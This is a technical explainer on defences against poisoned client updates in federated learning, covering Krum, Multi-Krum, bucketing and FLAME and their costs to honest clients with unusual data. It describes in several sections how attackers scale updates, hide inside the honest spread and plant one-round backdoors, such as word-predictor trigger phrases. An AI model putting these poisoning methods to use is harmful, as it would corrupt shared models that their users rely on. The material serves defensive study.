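# Filtering malicious updates in federated learning: what a defence must achieve and what it costs honest clients

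## How federated learning works and what a filter must do

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on raw data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or household devices. Each client trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends the resulting change in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a central server, which merges the changes into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. What people type on their phones, including passwords, is good training material for a word predictor, but much of it is too private to collect in a data centre.

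The server cannot see clients' data, so it cannot check how a client computed its update. A malicious client can send a poisoned update that ruins the shared model or plants hidden behaviour in it. A filtering defence tries to recognise and discard such updates before the server merges the rest. This is hard mainly because honest clients also send unusual updates, and discarding those excludes the people whose data the model most lacks.

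### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, usually hundreds or thousands of them. A round has four steps:

1. The server picks a random set of clients and sends each of them the current global model, $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client trains the model on its own data, typically for a few passes.
3. Each client sends back its update $\Delta_k$, the difference between its trained model and $w_t$.
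4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the global model.

McMahan and colleagues weighted each client by its number of training examples $n_k$, out of $n$ examples held by all the clients in the round:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

This rule is called Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. The server must trust the $n_k$ that each client reports, so a client that claims a million examples can outweigh all the others. Most work on attacks therefore gives all $m$ clients in the round the same weight, $1/m$. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), a backdoor defence, justifies equal weights for this reason. Averaging is still unsafe with equal weights, because an attacker can multiply its update by a large factor before sending it.

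Averaging depends on the clients starting from the same parameters. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit recognisers trained from different random parameters, the result was far worse than either model, but when both had started from the same parameters, the average was better than either. The shared start also helps a filter because all updates in a round are displacements from the same $w_t$. The server can therefore compare their lengths and directions, and clients with similar data tend to send similar updates.

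A filter sits between steps 3 and 4. It sorts the updates into an accepted set $A$ and a rejected remainder, and the server averages only over $A$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{k \in A} \Delta_k$$

A filter either accepts or rejects each update as a whole. Several defences also use clipping, a milder measure that scales down any update longer than a set limit.

The server bases its decision on the global model, the updates, and whatever it kept from earlier rounds. An update is a long list of numbers, about 1.7 million of them for one of the small image classifiers in the original experiments. The server does not have the clients' data and cannot tell whether a client followed the training instructions. Researchers disagree on whether the server has any data of its own. *DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) assumes that it has none, while *FL-CLEANER* (Ben Ghali, Coatrieux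 and Bellafqira, 2025) gives it a small sample of test data, on which it can run every model it receives.

Updates leak information about the data behind them. In a simple word-count model, for example, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal exactly which words a user typed. Some deployments therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the sum of the updates. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) points out that this also leaves a filter with nothing to inspect. An ordinary filter therefore needs clients to let the server see their individual updates. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) instead tries to inspect updates in protected areas inside processors, where the server cannot see them.

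### Two kinds of attack

A Byzantine attack is meant to destroy the global model's accuracy on all inputs. The name comes from distributed computing, where a Byzantine machine may behave in any way, through malice or malfunction. In a simple version called sign flipping, the client trains honestly, then reverses the sign of its update, which pushes the model towards error.

A backdoor attack aims at a model that works normally except on inputs with a trigger. For a word predictor, the trigger might be the phrase "pasta from astoria tastes" and the attacker's chosen continuation "delicious", which turns the keyboard into covert advertising. For a system that detects network intrusions, the trigger might be the traffic pattern of one piece of malware, which the corrupted model lets pass as harmless. If $T$ is the set of triggered inputs, $c$ the attacker's answer, and $f(w,x)$ the answer of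 model $w$ to input $x$, the attacker wants a corrupted model $w'$ such that

$$f(w',x) = c \ \text{ for } x \in T, \qquad f(w',x) = f(w,x) \ \text{ for all other } x.$$

Attackers can plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding mislabelled examples to a client's training set, or by model poisoning, which means controlling the client and shaping its update directly. Model poisoning is much stronger. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had to compromise only 8 to make the backdoor work half the time, whereas an attacker limited to data poisoning needed 400.

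The second half of the formula, the part about all other inputs, serves to conceal the attack. If ordinary accuracy falls, the server can detect that something is wrong and throw out the suspect updates. If it cannot identify which updates are to blame, it can repeat the training with different subsets of clients until the problem disappears. A model that performs badly may also never reach users, in which case no one would type the trigger.

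Nguyen and colleagues conclude that Byzantine attacks are the easier problem, since a server can test the models it receives and drop the bad ones. Ben Ghali and colleagues take these attacks more seriously because, in an unprotected system, one successful round is often enough to ruin the model, and further honest training rarely repairs it. These views are compatible because the damage is easy to detect with test data, but some servers have none. A server that checks only the merged model also detects the damage a round late and cannot identify who caused it.

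### Four demands

A filtering defence has four requirements. The filter should catch every malicious update in every round, and it should not reject honest clients. The trained global model's clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on ordinary inputs, should match what the same training would have reached with no attack and no defence, and its backdoor success rate should fall. The list derives from *DeepSight*, which was mainly concerned with sparing honest clients with unusual data. The requirement to catch every malicious update in every round comes from *FL-CLEANER*.

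Good filtering decisions and a good model usually go together, but either can occur without the other. A filter might reject every malicious update along with those from the only three clients who hold pictures of a rare disease, and the model would then never learn the disease. Another filter might miss two weakly poisoned updates among seventy honest ones, yet the honest updates may dilute the backdoor until it no longer works. In a Byzantine attack, one surviving update can be enough to ruin the model, so catching every malicious update is close to necessary, whereas it is only one of several ways to stop a backdoor.

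Even a filter with a high detection rate can be very unlikely to catch every malicious update in every round. Suppose a filter catches each malicious update with probability 99%, independently of the others, and 20 malicious updates arrive per round. The chance that it catches all 20 in a given round is $0.99^{20}$, about 82%. The chance that it catches all 1,000 over 50 rounds is $0.99^{1000}$, roughly 1 in 23,000.

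### Measuring the filter and the model

Four ratios describe a filter's decisions. Suppose 100 updates arrive, 20 of them malicious, and the filter rejects 25, of which 18 are malicious.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest | 7 | 73 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of malicious updates that the filter rejects: 18/20, or 90%.
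- The false-positive rate is the share of honest updates that the filter rejects: 7/80, or 8.75%.
- Precision is the share of rejected updates that were malicious: 18/25, or 72%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of accepted updates that were honest: 73/75, or 97.3%.

Papers report different pairs of measures from this list, which makes their results hard to compare. *FL-CLEANER* reports recall and the false-positive rate, while *DeepSight* reports precision and negative predictive value. *CrowdGuard* reports recall and the true-negative rate (91.25% here), which is 100% minus the false-positive rate.

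Precision and negative predictive value change with the number of attackers even when the filter stays the same. With 5 malicious updates in 100 instead of 20, and the same recall and false-positive rate, precision drops from 72% to about 35%, so most rejected updates now come from honest clients. Negative predictive value rises as attackers become rarer, and it can be high even for a useless filter. A filter that accepts everything scores 80% in the example above and 95% when only 5 updates are malicious. A defence that runs permanently will face many rounds with no attackers at all, where recall is undefined and only the false-positive rate is still informative.

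None of the four ratios shows which honest clients are rejected. If a filter rejects seven of 80 honest clients, the false-positive rate is 8.75% whoever they are. Rejecting seven at random has almost no effect on the model when the clients are similar, but if those seven are the only ones who write in a minority language, the model won't learn that language.

For the model, clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that it gets right. The backdoor success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer:

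$$\text{backdoor success rate} = \frac{|\{x \in T : f(w,x) = c\}|}{|T|}$$

This second figure should be compared with the rate for the same model when nobody attacks it. That rate may be above zero, because a model with no backdoor still makes mistakes, and some of them happen to match the attacker's answer.

### Why honest clients look suspicious

Statisticians call data independent and identically distributed, or IID, when every example comes separately from the same source. If a server dealt out one large dataset to its clients at random, each client would hold a small but fair sample of the whole. Real clients hold their own photographs, patients or messages, and no single client's data represents the population. Data of this kind are non-IID. In their survey *Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Ye, Fang and colleagues (2023) sort the differences into four forms:

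- Label skew: clients hold the classes in different proportions. One user's handwriting samples contain mostly threes, another's mostly eights.
- Feature skew: the same class looks different from client to client, as when two people write the same digit with different strokes.
- Quality skew: some clients have noisier data or more wrong labels than others.
- Quantity skew: some clients have far more data than others.

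Most experiments simulate label skew, quantity skew or a mixture, because feature and quality skew are hard to produce from a standard dataset. A filter's good results on "non-IID data" therefore usually cover only label and quantity skew. They usually leave out honest clients with many wrong labels, which probably resemble an attacker who mislabels on purpose more than other honest clients do.

The common tool for simulating label skew is the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution whose random draws are themselves lists of proportions. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw for each client a list $q$ of class proportions,

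$$q \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha\, p),$$

where $p$ holds the proportions in the whole population and $\alpha$ sets how closely clients follow them. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, all clients come to have the same mix. As it approaches zero, each client holds a single class. The authors split CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. At the most skewed setting plain averaging reached 30.1% accuracy, against 86.0% for ordinary training on the pooled data. They raised the 30.1% to 76.9% by adding momentum on the server, which carries part of earlier rounds' movement into the present one. No attacker took part in any of this. A low accuracy under some defence may therefore come from the skew, and only a run at the same $\alpha$ without attack or defence can separate the two.

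Papers do not all use the same scale for $\alpha$. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses $\alpha = 0.5$ for severe skew, but it gives every class a weight of $\alpha$, whereas Hsu and colleagues divide $\alpha$ among the classes. With ten equally common classes, the 2026 setting is equivalent to $\alpha = 5$ on Hsu and colleagues' scale. Each class then makes up 10% of a client's data on average, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 24 at $\alpha = 0.5$ on Hsu and colleagues' scale. Ben Ghali and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ in a third scheme, which divides each class among the clients and so also produces some quantity skew.

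An honest client with rare data can look like an attacker. In most classifiers, each class has a bias, a parameter that makes the model more or less likely to predict that class. The gradient of the training loss for this bias (the slope that training follows downhill) equals the average probability the model gives the class, minus the class's share of the client's data. At the start of training, a digit recogniser gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 0.1. If a client has equal numbers of all digits, the ten gradients are close to zero. If an honest client has only sevens, the gradient is −0.9 for seven and +0.1 for every other digit. An attacker who relabels all its images as sevens produces the same ten gradients.

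The two updates do differ elsewhere in the network, since one client's images really show sevens. But the server cannot see the images, and a filter that measures distance from the other clients' updates rates both as outliers. The attacker can also adjust, either by training with an extra penalty for moving away from the global model or by shrinking its update, until it is closer to the average than the honest client is. The honest client has no reason to adjust because it does not know it is under suspicion.

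### The honest majority

Almost all of this work assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. The attacker controls those clients completely and, in most papers, knows which defence the server runs. Filters rely on the assumption of an honest majority. When more than half of the updates are honest, the attacker cannot push the median of any single measurement, such as the length of an update, outside the range of the honest values, so the server can use that median as a reference point.

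The problem has no solution unless a majority of clients are honest. If clients split into two equal groups whose updates lead to different models, and only one group is honest, the correct model is the honest group's. But the server receives the same updates whichever group is honest, so it cannot determine which model is correct.

Non-IID data lower the limit further. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measure the disagreement among honest clients by two constants, $G$ and $B$. The average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean is at most $G^2$ plus $B^2$ times the squared length of that mean. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a good model unless the malicious share is below

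$$\frac{1}{2 + B^2}.$$

The limit on the malicious share of clients is one half when $B = 0$, one third when $B = 1$ and one sixth when $B = 2$. The proof adds a third group to the earlier picture of two. A minority of clients pulls towards one model and an equally large minority towards another, while the remaining clients have a loss so flat that they hardly pull at all. Either minority could be the malicious one, and the remaining clients, though honest and numerous, provide little evidence of which it is. The theorem describes the worst case over all problems with a given $B$, so a particular system may tolerate a larger malicious share. Still, typical tests of filters make 25% or 30% of the clients malicious, which is well below one half but close to one third.

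An honest majority among all clients also does not ensure one in each round, because the server samples clients. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 at random, the honest clients fail to form a majority in about 14% of rounds and are outnumbered in about 4%. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) shows more generally that when the server samples few clients, training may fail to converge even under an averaging rule built to withstand Byzantine updates. In *CrowdGuard*, Rieger and colleagues therefore assume an honest majority both in the whole population and in every round. Larger samples make the second assumption safe. If the server draws 50 clients instead of 10, as in the *FL-CLEANER* experiments, the chance of a round without an honest majority is far below one in a thousand.

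## Krum (2017): the damage one malicious update can do

Krum keeps one update per round and discards the rest. It was the first aggregation rule with a proof that it withstands Byzantine clients. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues designed it in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), after proving that averaging cannot tolerate even one such client.

### Why averaging fails

Suppose that ten clients each send an update consisting of one number. Nine are honest and send +1. The tenth is malicious and wants the average to be −10. The ten numbers must then add up to −100, and since the honest ones add up to 9, the attacker sends −109:

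$$\frac{9 \times 1 - 109}{10} = -10$$

The same trick works on updates with millions of parameters, because the server averages each parameter separately. If $m$ clients send updates and the attacker wants the average to equal some vector $U$, it sends

$$\Delta_m = m\,U - \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} \Delta_k.$$

Adding honest clients does not stop the attack. Against 999 of them, the attacker sends −10,999. Unequal weights do not stop it either, because the attacker can account for its own weight when choosing what to send. The server could cancel the attack by giving the attacker a weight of zero, but it would first have to know which client is the attacker.

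The attacker can hit the target exactly only if it knows what everyone else sent, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that it does. It can do almost as much harm without that knowledge. If it guesses that the honest updates add up to zero and sends −100, the average is −9.1.

### How Krum selects an update

A value of −109 is easy to spot among nine values of +1. A simple remedy is to pick the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, which works against one attacker but fails against two. Suppose eight honest clients send +1, one attacker sends −98 to pull the average of all ten updates down to −10, and a second attacker sends −10. The sum of squared distances is 8,712 for the −10 and 9,922 for each +1, so the server picks the −10.

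Another remedy is for the server to examine every group of $m-f$ updates, where $f$ is the number of malicious updates it wants to withstand, and keep the most compact group. Collusion no longer helps the attackers, but with 50 updates and $f = 12$ the server must examine about 121 billion groups.

Krum combines the two ideas at a manageable cost, by leaving the most distant updates out of each sum. The server fixes $f$ in advance and then takes three steps:

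1. It calculates the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. It gives each update a score, which is the sum of the squared distances to the $m-f-2$ updates nearest to it.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score to the global model and discards all the others.

In the example with two attackers, $m = 10$ and $f = 2$, so each score covers the six nearest updates. Each +1 is identical to seven others and scores 0. The six updates nearest to the −10 are all honest, each at a squared distance of 121, so the −10 scores 726. The −98 is not among the six nearest to any other update, so it doesn't affect their scores. Krum returns +1, which has the lowest score.

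The rule requires $2f + 2 < m$, which allows at most 3 malicious updates among 10, or 48 among 100. Every score then includes at least one distance to an honest update, so attackers cannot get a low score just by sending identical copies. Each score also leaves out $f+1$ updates, at least one of which must be honest, so any malicious update counted in an honest client's score is at least as close to that client's update as some other honest update is.

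### What the theorem guarantees

Blanchard and colleagues assume that the honest updates are IID and that each equals the true gradient $g$ on average. They also assume that the noise is small. If an update has $d$ parameters, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, an honest update typically lies at a distance of $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ from $g$. The theorem requires

$$\eta \sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{2\left(m - f + \frac{f(m-f-2) + f^2(m-f-1)}{m-2f-2}\right)}.$$

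For ten clients and $f = 2$, $\eta$ is 6, so the typical error of an honest update must be less than a sixth of the gradient's length. For 51 clients and $f = 12$, it must be less than about a twenty-third of that length. Clients can reduce this error by using more examples per update, but halving it takes four times as many.

If these conditions hold, Krum's output points on average less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, so training makes progress. Gradients shrink as the model approaches a good solution, but the noise may not. Eventually the noise is too large relative to the gradient for the conditions to hold, and attackers can use it to bias the selection. The theorem guarantees only that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat, with a gradient norm of at most $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. This guarantee requires further assumptions about the shape of the loss, and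 a flat region may not contain a good model.

Under the theorem's assumptions, Krum can still select a malicious update. The hardest part of the proof covers rounds in which this happens and shows that the selected update cannot be far from the honest ones. This limits the damage a Byzantine attacker can do in one round, but it offers little protection from backdoors, because an update can be close to the honest ones and still carry a backdoor.

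### Multi-Krum and the cost of discarding honest updates

In a round with 100 updates, 20 of them malicious, Krum rejects 99. If the one it keeps is honest, recall is 100%, but the false-positive rate is 79/80 (almost 99%) and precision is 20/99 (about 20%). The model also loses the main benefit of averaging, which is cancelling out the noise in different clients' updates.

Multi-Krum reduces this drawback by averaging several updates with low scores. Blanchard and colleagues described two versions. In the first, the server runs Krum, removes the update it selects from the pool, and repeats. In the second, the server scores all the updates once and takes those with the lowest scores. They sketched a proof for the first version and left the second open. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) supplied a proof for the second.

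They measure a rule by the worst-case squared distance between its output and the average of the honest updates, relative to the spread of those updates. With 100 updates and 20 attackers, their bounds put this ratio between 1.6 and 7.8 for Krum and between 1.3 and 4.4 for Multi-Krum averaging 80 updates. Practitioners prefer Multi-Krum, and it has done better in several experimental comparisons, but the bounds don't prove that it is better in this case because the ranges overlap. Multi-Krum still rejects a fixed number of updates, so a server that keeps 80 of 100 excludes 20 honest clients in every round without an attack.

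When clients' data are non-IID, Krum excludes some clients more often than others. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a digit recogniser with 20 honest clients, no attackers, and a dataset in which some digits were much rarer than others. With IID data, Krum reached 98.0% accuracy, close to the 98.8% of plain averaging. With non-IID data, averaging stayed at 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9% and a rule that takes the median of each parameter fell to 80.4%. These models had learned only the two or three most common digits.

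Krum returns one client's update, and when clients differ enough, no single update represents them all. If half the clients send +1 and half send −1, the average is 0, but Krum can return only +1 or −1. The published version of the paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), treats clients with unusual data as faulty, listing biases in local datasets among the causes of Byzantine failure, alongside software bugs and attackers.

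### Malicious updates inside the honest spread

Krum relies on harmful updates being far from honest ones, but *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an update can do harm without being far away. In the paper's attack, all malicious clients send the same update, which differs from the honest average by about one standard deviation in every parameter. A shift of that size is normal for any single parameter, but the attack shifts all of them at once and repeats this every round. If the data are IID, the attacker can estimate the average and spread of the honest updates from its own clients, without seeing the honest updates.

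Krum tends to select such an update, as a short calculation shows. If parameters vary independently, the squared distance between two honest updates is $2\sigma^2$ per parameter on average. A malicious update shifted from the mean by one standard deviation is equally far from an honest one, with $\sigma^2$ coming from the honest update's variance and $\sigma^2$ from the shift. The malicious copies are also at zero distance from one another, so their scores are lower than those of honest updates.

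Baruch and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images with 51 clients, a fifth of them malicious. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. The attack cut accuracy by 66% of its value under Krum and by 45% under the trimmed mean, which drops extreme values of each parameter before averaging. Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and then applies a trimmed mean, lost 52%. Plain averaging lost the least, 28%, because the honest majority diluted the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation. Averaging is still unsafe, because an attacker can have one client send the equivalent of −109 and use the rest for the subtler attack.

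The same method plants backdoors with even smaller changes. With 24% of clients malicious and shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations, the backdoor success rate on CIFAR-10 was 95.1% under Krum and 7.3% under averaging. Clean accuracy under Krum fell to 52.5%, which might not look suspicious if the server has no earlier model for comparison.

### Small pushes that add up

A rule that bounds the attacker's influence in each round may still fail over many rounds. Suppose the noise in a client's updates has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker adds a push of 0.1 in the same direction every round. The push is too small to stand out in any single round. After 100 rounds, the accumulated noise and the accumulated push are both about 10. After 10,000 rounds, the noise has grown to about 100 and the push to 1,000.

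Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, turned this into a theorem about rules that use only the current round's updates. Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and the medians are all of this kind. For any such rule, the theorem constructs a training problem on which the loss stays above its minimum by an amount of order

$$\frac{\delta \sigma^2}{\mu},$$

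however long training continues. Here $\delta$ is the malicious share, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the honest gradients, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The setting is otherwise favourable to the server, with IID data, a bowl-shaped loss and the same malicious clients throughout. The attackers do know what every honest client computes.

The remedy is for each client to apply momentum, sending the server a running average of its recent gradients instead of only the latest one. Averaging reduces the noise in honest clients' gradients but not an attacker's constant push, so the push can be detected. Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with centred clipping, which limits how far each update may lie from the previous round's result. On CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, this combination came very close to the accuracy of training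 without attackers, even against the attack of Baruch and colleagues.

The proof depends on the malicious clients staying the same. If attackers can switch identities every round, the limit applies to every rule, with or without memory. The paper suggests registering participants to prevent this. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) describes a related problem in which a client that has stopped misbehaving can still distort the result through its recorded past. In federated learning with millions of phones, many clients also take part too rarely to have a useful history.

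### The floor under non-IID data

More rounds and larger samples reduce noise, but they do not remove real differences between clients. The bucketing paper proves that when clients' data differ and attackers are present, it may be impossible for any rule to bring training to the exact optimum. It assumes a fixed set of malicious clients and a bound on how far each honest client's gradient can be from the honest average.

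A small example shows where the error comes from. Ten clients send one number each, and the server knows that two may be malicious. It receives eight zeros and two ones. If the clients that sent ones are malicious, the correct average is 0. If they are honest and two of those that sent zeros are malicious, the correct average is 2/8, or 0.25. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so any answer it gives is off by at least 0.125 in one of them.

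Bareilles and colleagues give the general form of this limit. If a rule's worst-case error is bounded at all, its squared error relative to the honest spread can reach at least

$$\frac{f}{m-2f},$$

which is one third for ten clients and two attackers. The bound applies to IID data too, but there the spread is only noise, and clients can shrink it with more examples or momentum. With non-IID data the spread remains. The bucketing paper makes an exception for mild differences and for models large enough to fit every client's data at once. In the second case all the honest gradients approach zero at the same solution, so the clients no longer disagree there.

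Attackers can exploit the differences without sending anything abnormal. In an attack that Karimireddy and colleagues call *mimic*, every malicious client copies the update of one honest client, so that update counts several times. No filter can tell the copies from a genuine update by their content. In a test with 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, Krum's accuracy on digits was 90.4% with IID data but 37.3% with non-IID data. Plain averaging reached 92.7% on the same non-IID data.

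Bucketing averages the updates in small random groups before applying a rule such as Krum. These averages differ less than individual updates do, so an honest client with rare data is more likely to influence the result. But one malicious client can contaminate its whole group. With groups of two, if 10% of clients are malicious, up to 20% of groups can be contaminated. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that random grouping may leave the averages as different as the original updates, so bucketing cannot guarantee an improvement in every round.

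### Planting a backdoor in one round

A backdoor attacker can use the same arithmetic as the attacker who sent −109. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a model $X$ that performed both the ordinary task and the backdoor task, and then sent a magnified version of its difference from the current global model:

$$\Delta \approx \gamma\,(X - w_t)$$

The factor $\gamma$ offsets the small weight the server gives to one update. In the experiments, the server added a hundredth of each update to the model, so $\gamma$ was 100. The attacker did not need to know the honest updates, because these largely cancel each other out once training is nearly finished. After the server merged the updates, the global model was approximately $X$.

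They tested the attack on two tasks. In the first, 100 clients with non-IID data trained a CIFAR-10 classifier, with 10 taking part in each round, and the attacker wanted it to label cars with some unusual feature, such as a racing stripe, as birds. The second was the word-prediction task, with Reddit users as clients and 100 taking part in each round. After one malicious client took part in a single round, the backdoor success rate rose at once to almost 100%, and clean accuracy did not change. Data poisoning alone, without the magnification, failed to plant the backdoor. In another test, one update planted ten word-prediction backdoors, each with a success rate of at least 90%, and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

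The backdoors then faded at very different speeds. Even a fairly weak one, which made the predictor complete "like driving" with "Jeep", worked for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors with common trigger phrases tended to disappear sooner, probably because honest clients' own sentences contained the same phrases and retrained the model to continue them normally. A backdoor with a rare trigger phrase can last much longer, because most of the word predictor's parameters belong to individual words and clients change only those for words in their own data. On CIFAR-10, the success rate dropped after the attack and later rose again without further malicious updates, so a low rate shortly after an attack does not prove that the backdoor is gone.

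How long a backdoor lasts also depends on when it is planted. Early in training, honest updates are large and point in similar directions, so they overwrite whatever the attacker added. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, describe backdoors from this stage as vanishing within a single round. Near the end of training, honest updates mostly cancel out and do not overwrite the backdoor. In the word-prediction task, backdoors planted after round 1,000 of 10,000 tended to last a long time. An attacker cannot choose when the server will select its client, but many systems keep training after release, which gives it repeated chances. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) nevertheless considers one-round replacement less realistic than a backdoor built up over many rounds.

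### What changes when updates have a size limit

If the server averages updates of any size, one malicious update that the filter misses is enough for either type of attack. Whether users are exposed to a backdoor depends on when the attack happens and how soon honest training erases the backdoor.

If the server clips every update to a length of at most $S$ and averages $m$ of them, a missed update contributes at most $S/m$ to the global model. In the first example, with a limit of 1, the attacker can send at worst −1, so the average is 0.8 and training slows down but still moves in the right direction. One missed update is then not enough for a Byzantine attack, although a large group of attackers, or a smaller one that keeps pushing in the same direction, may still succeed.

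The same limit makes a one-round backdoor harder but not impossible. Bagdasaryan and colleagues clipped updates and added a little random noise to the average, in rounds of 1,000 clients. The backdoor remained effective if the attacker controlled at least 50 of them (5%), though some trigger sentences worked much better than others. A limit strict enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced accuracy on clean data.

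A size limit gives this protection only if the server averages many updates. Krum gives one update the full weight, so a malicious update needs no magnification and can stay well within any reasonable limit. If Krum selects it, that one update can be enough to plant a backdoor even with clipping. Late in training, honest updates scatter widely around the global model, so an attacker who submits a backdoored model very close to the global model is likely to get the lowest score. In a simulated round of 1,000 clients, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of the clients had a high probability of having a malicious model selected.

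Even weak updates can plant a backdoor if a few get through over many rounds. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, trained a digit recogniser for 12,000 rounds with 3% malicious clients. The backdoor success rate eventually approached 100% under every existing defence they tested, including Multi-Krum, clipping and *FLAME*. When the model reached 99% clean accuracy, the success rate was no more than 1%, so a server that stopped training then would have avoided most of the harm. But with 25% malicious clients, the model learned the backdoor before it learned to recognise digits.

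## FLAME (2021): filtering backed by clipping and noise

In FLAME, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no server can guarantee to detect every backdoored model, because an attacker controls both the direction and the length of its update and can make it very hard to recognise. Their filter therefore targets only the updates likely to do the most harm. The server then clips the accepted updates and adds random noise to the merged model, which should weaken any backdoor that the filter missed.

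FLAME has three objectives. The global model must not show the backdoor behaviour, it must keep its clean accuracy, and the defence must work without advance knowledge of the attack or of how clients' data differ. FLAME does not aim to catch every malicious update or to spare honest clients, although it tries to limit false positives because they reduce accuracy.

Each part of the defence deals with a different kind of malicious update. An attacker who trains heavily on backdoor data produces an update with an unusual direction, which the filter should reject. Clipping shortens an update that the attacker has scaled up. If an update resembles honest ones in both direction and length, only the noise can counter it.

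### One round under FLAME

Once the $m$ clients in a round have replied, the server takes four steps:

1. It measures the angle between every pair of clients' models.
2. It looks for a cluster that contains more than half of the models and rejects everything outside it.
3. It clips each accepted update to the median length of all $m$ updates.
4. It averages the clipped updates, adds the average to the global model, and adds noise to every parameter.

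The measure of angle is the cosine distance,

$$c(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert},$$

which is 0 for vectors with the same direction, 1 for perpendicular ones and 2 for opposite ones. Nguyen and colleagues chose it because magnifying an update does not change its direction. That holds for distances between updates, but their algorithm as printed compares whole models, $w_t + \Delta_k$. Magnifying $\Delta_k$ does turn the whole model away from $w_t$, which probably makes a magnified update easier to detect and a shrunken one harder.

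For step 2 the server uses HDBSCAN, a standard algorithm that finds regions where points lie close together. It joins the closest models first, then more distant ones, so groups grow and merge. HDBSCAN can return several clusters, but FLAME sets the minimum cluster size to $m/2 + 1$, so it can return only one. If a group of 55 models and a larger group containing it both qualify, the algorithm chooses the one with the more even density. It labels all other models as outliers.

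The clipping limit $S$ and the clipped update $\Delta'_k$ are

$$S = \text{median}\big(\lVert\Delta_1\rVert, \dots, \lVert\Delta_m\rVert\big), \qquad \Delta'_k = \Delta_k \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\right).$$

Suppose five updates have lengths 2, 3, 4, 5 and 40, and the filter accepts them all. The median is 4, so the server leaves the three shortest updates unchanged and scales the other two down to length 4, multiplying them by 0.8 and 0.1. This reduces the longest update's effect on the average from 8 to 0.8. The client that sent the update of length 5 may be honest, but it still loses a fifth of its influence. Because almost half of all updates are longer than the median, clipping shortens some honest updates even in rounds without an attack.

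FLAME takes the median over all updates, including rejected ones, so if most clients are honest, the median remains a safe reference point even if the filter has wrongly rejected many of them.

A limit that follows the median also falls during training, because honest updates become shorter as the model improves. In an intrusion detector, a fixed limit of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy to zero. A fixed limit of 10 left backdoor success at 100% when at least 35% of each attacker's training data was poisoned.

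The new global model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{k \in A}\Delta'_k + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad \sigma = \lambda S, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}.$$

Here $N(0,\sigma^2)$ stands for a separate random number for each parameter, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The constants $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ come from differential privacy, which the theorem below relies on. Nguyen and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.001$ for image classification and word prediction and $\lambda = 0.01$ for intrusion detection. The noise on each parameter is small, but over the 2.7 million parameters of the image classifier its total length is about 1.6 times the clipping limit. It disturbs training less than a malicious update of that length would, because its direction is random.

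### What the majority-cluster rule permits

With 100 clients, the accepted cluster must contain at least 51, so the filter can reject up to 49 in a round even if all 100 are honest. Suppose 55 hospitals use one brand of scanner and 45 use another. If the two brands lead to clearly different updates, the filter may accept the 55 and reject the 45. FLAME keeps no record of earlier rounds, so it could reject the same hospitals every time.

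The rule also does not ensure that most accepted updates are honest. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and their models lie in the densest region, the filter could accept all 30 of their updates and only 21 honest ones, raising the malicious share from 30% of clients to 59% of accepted updates.

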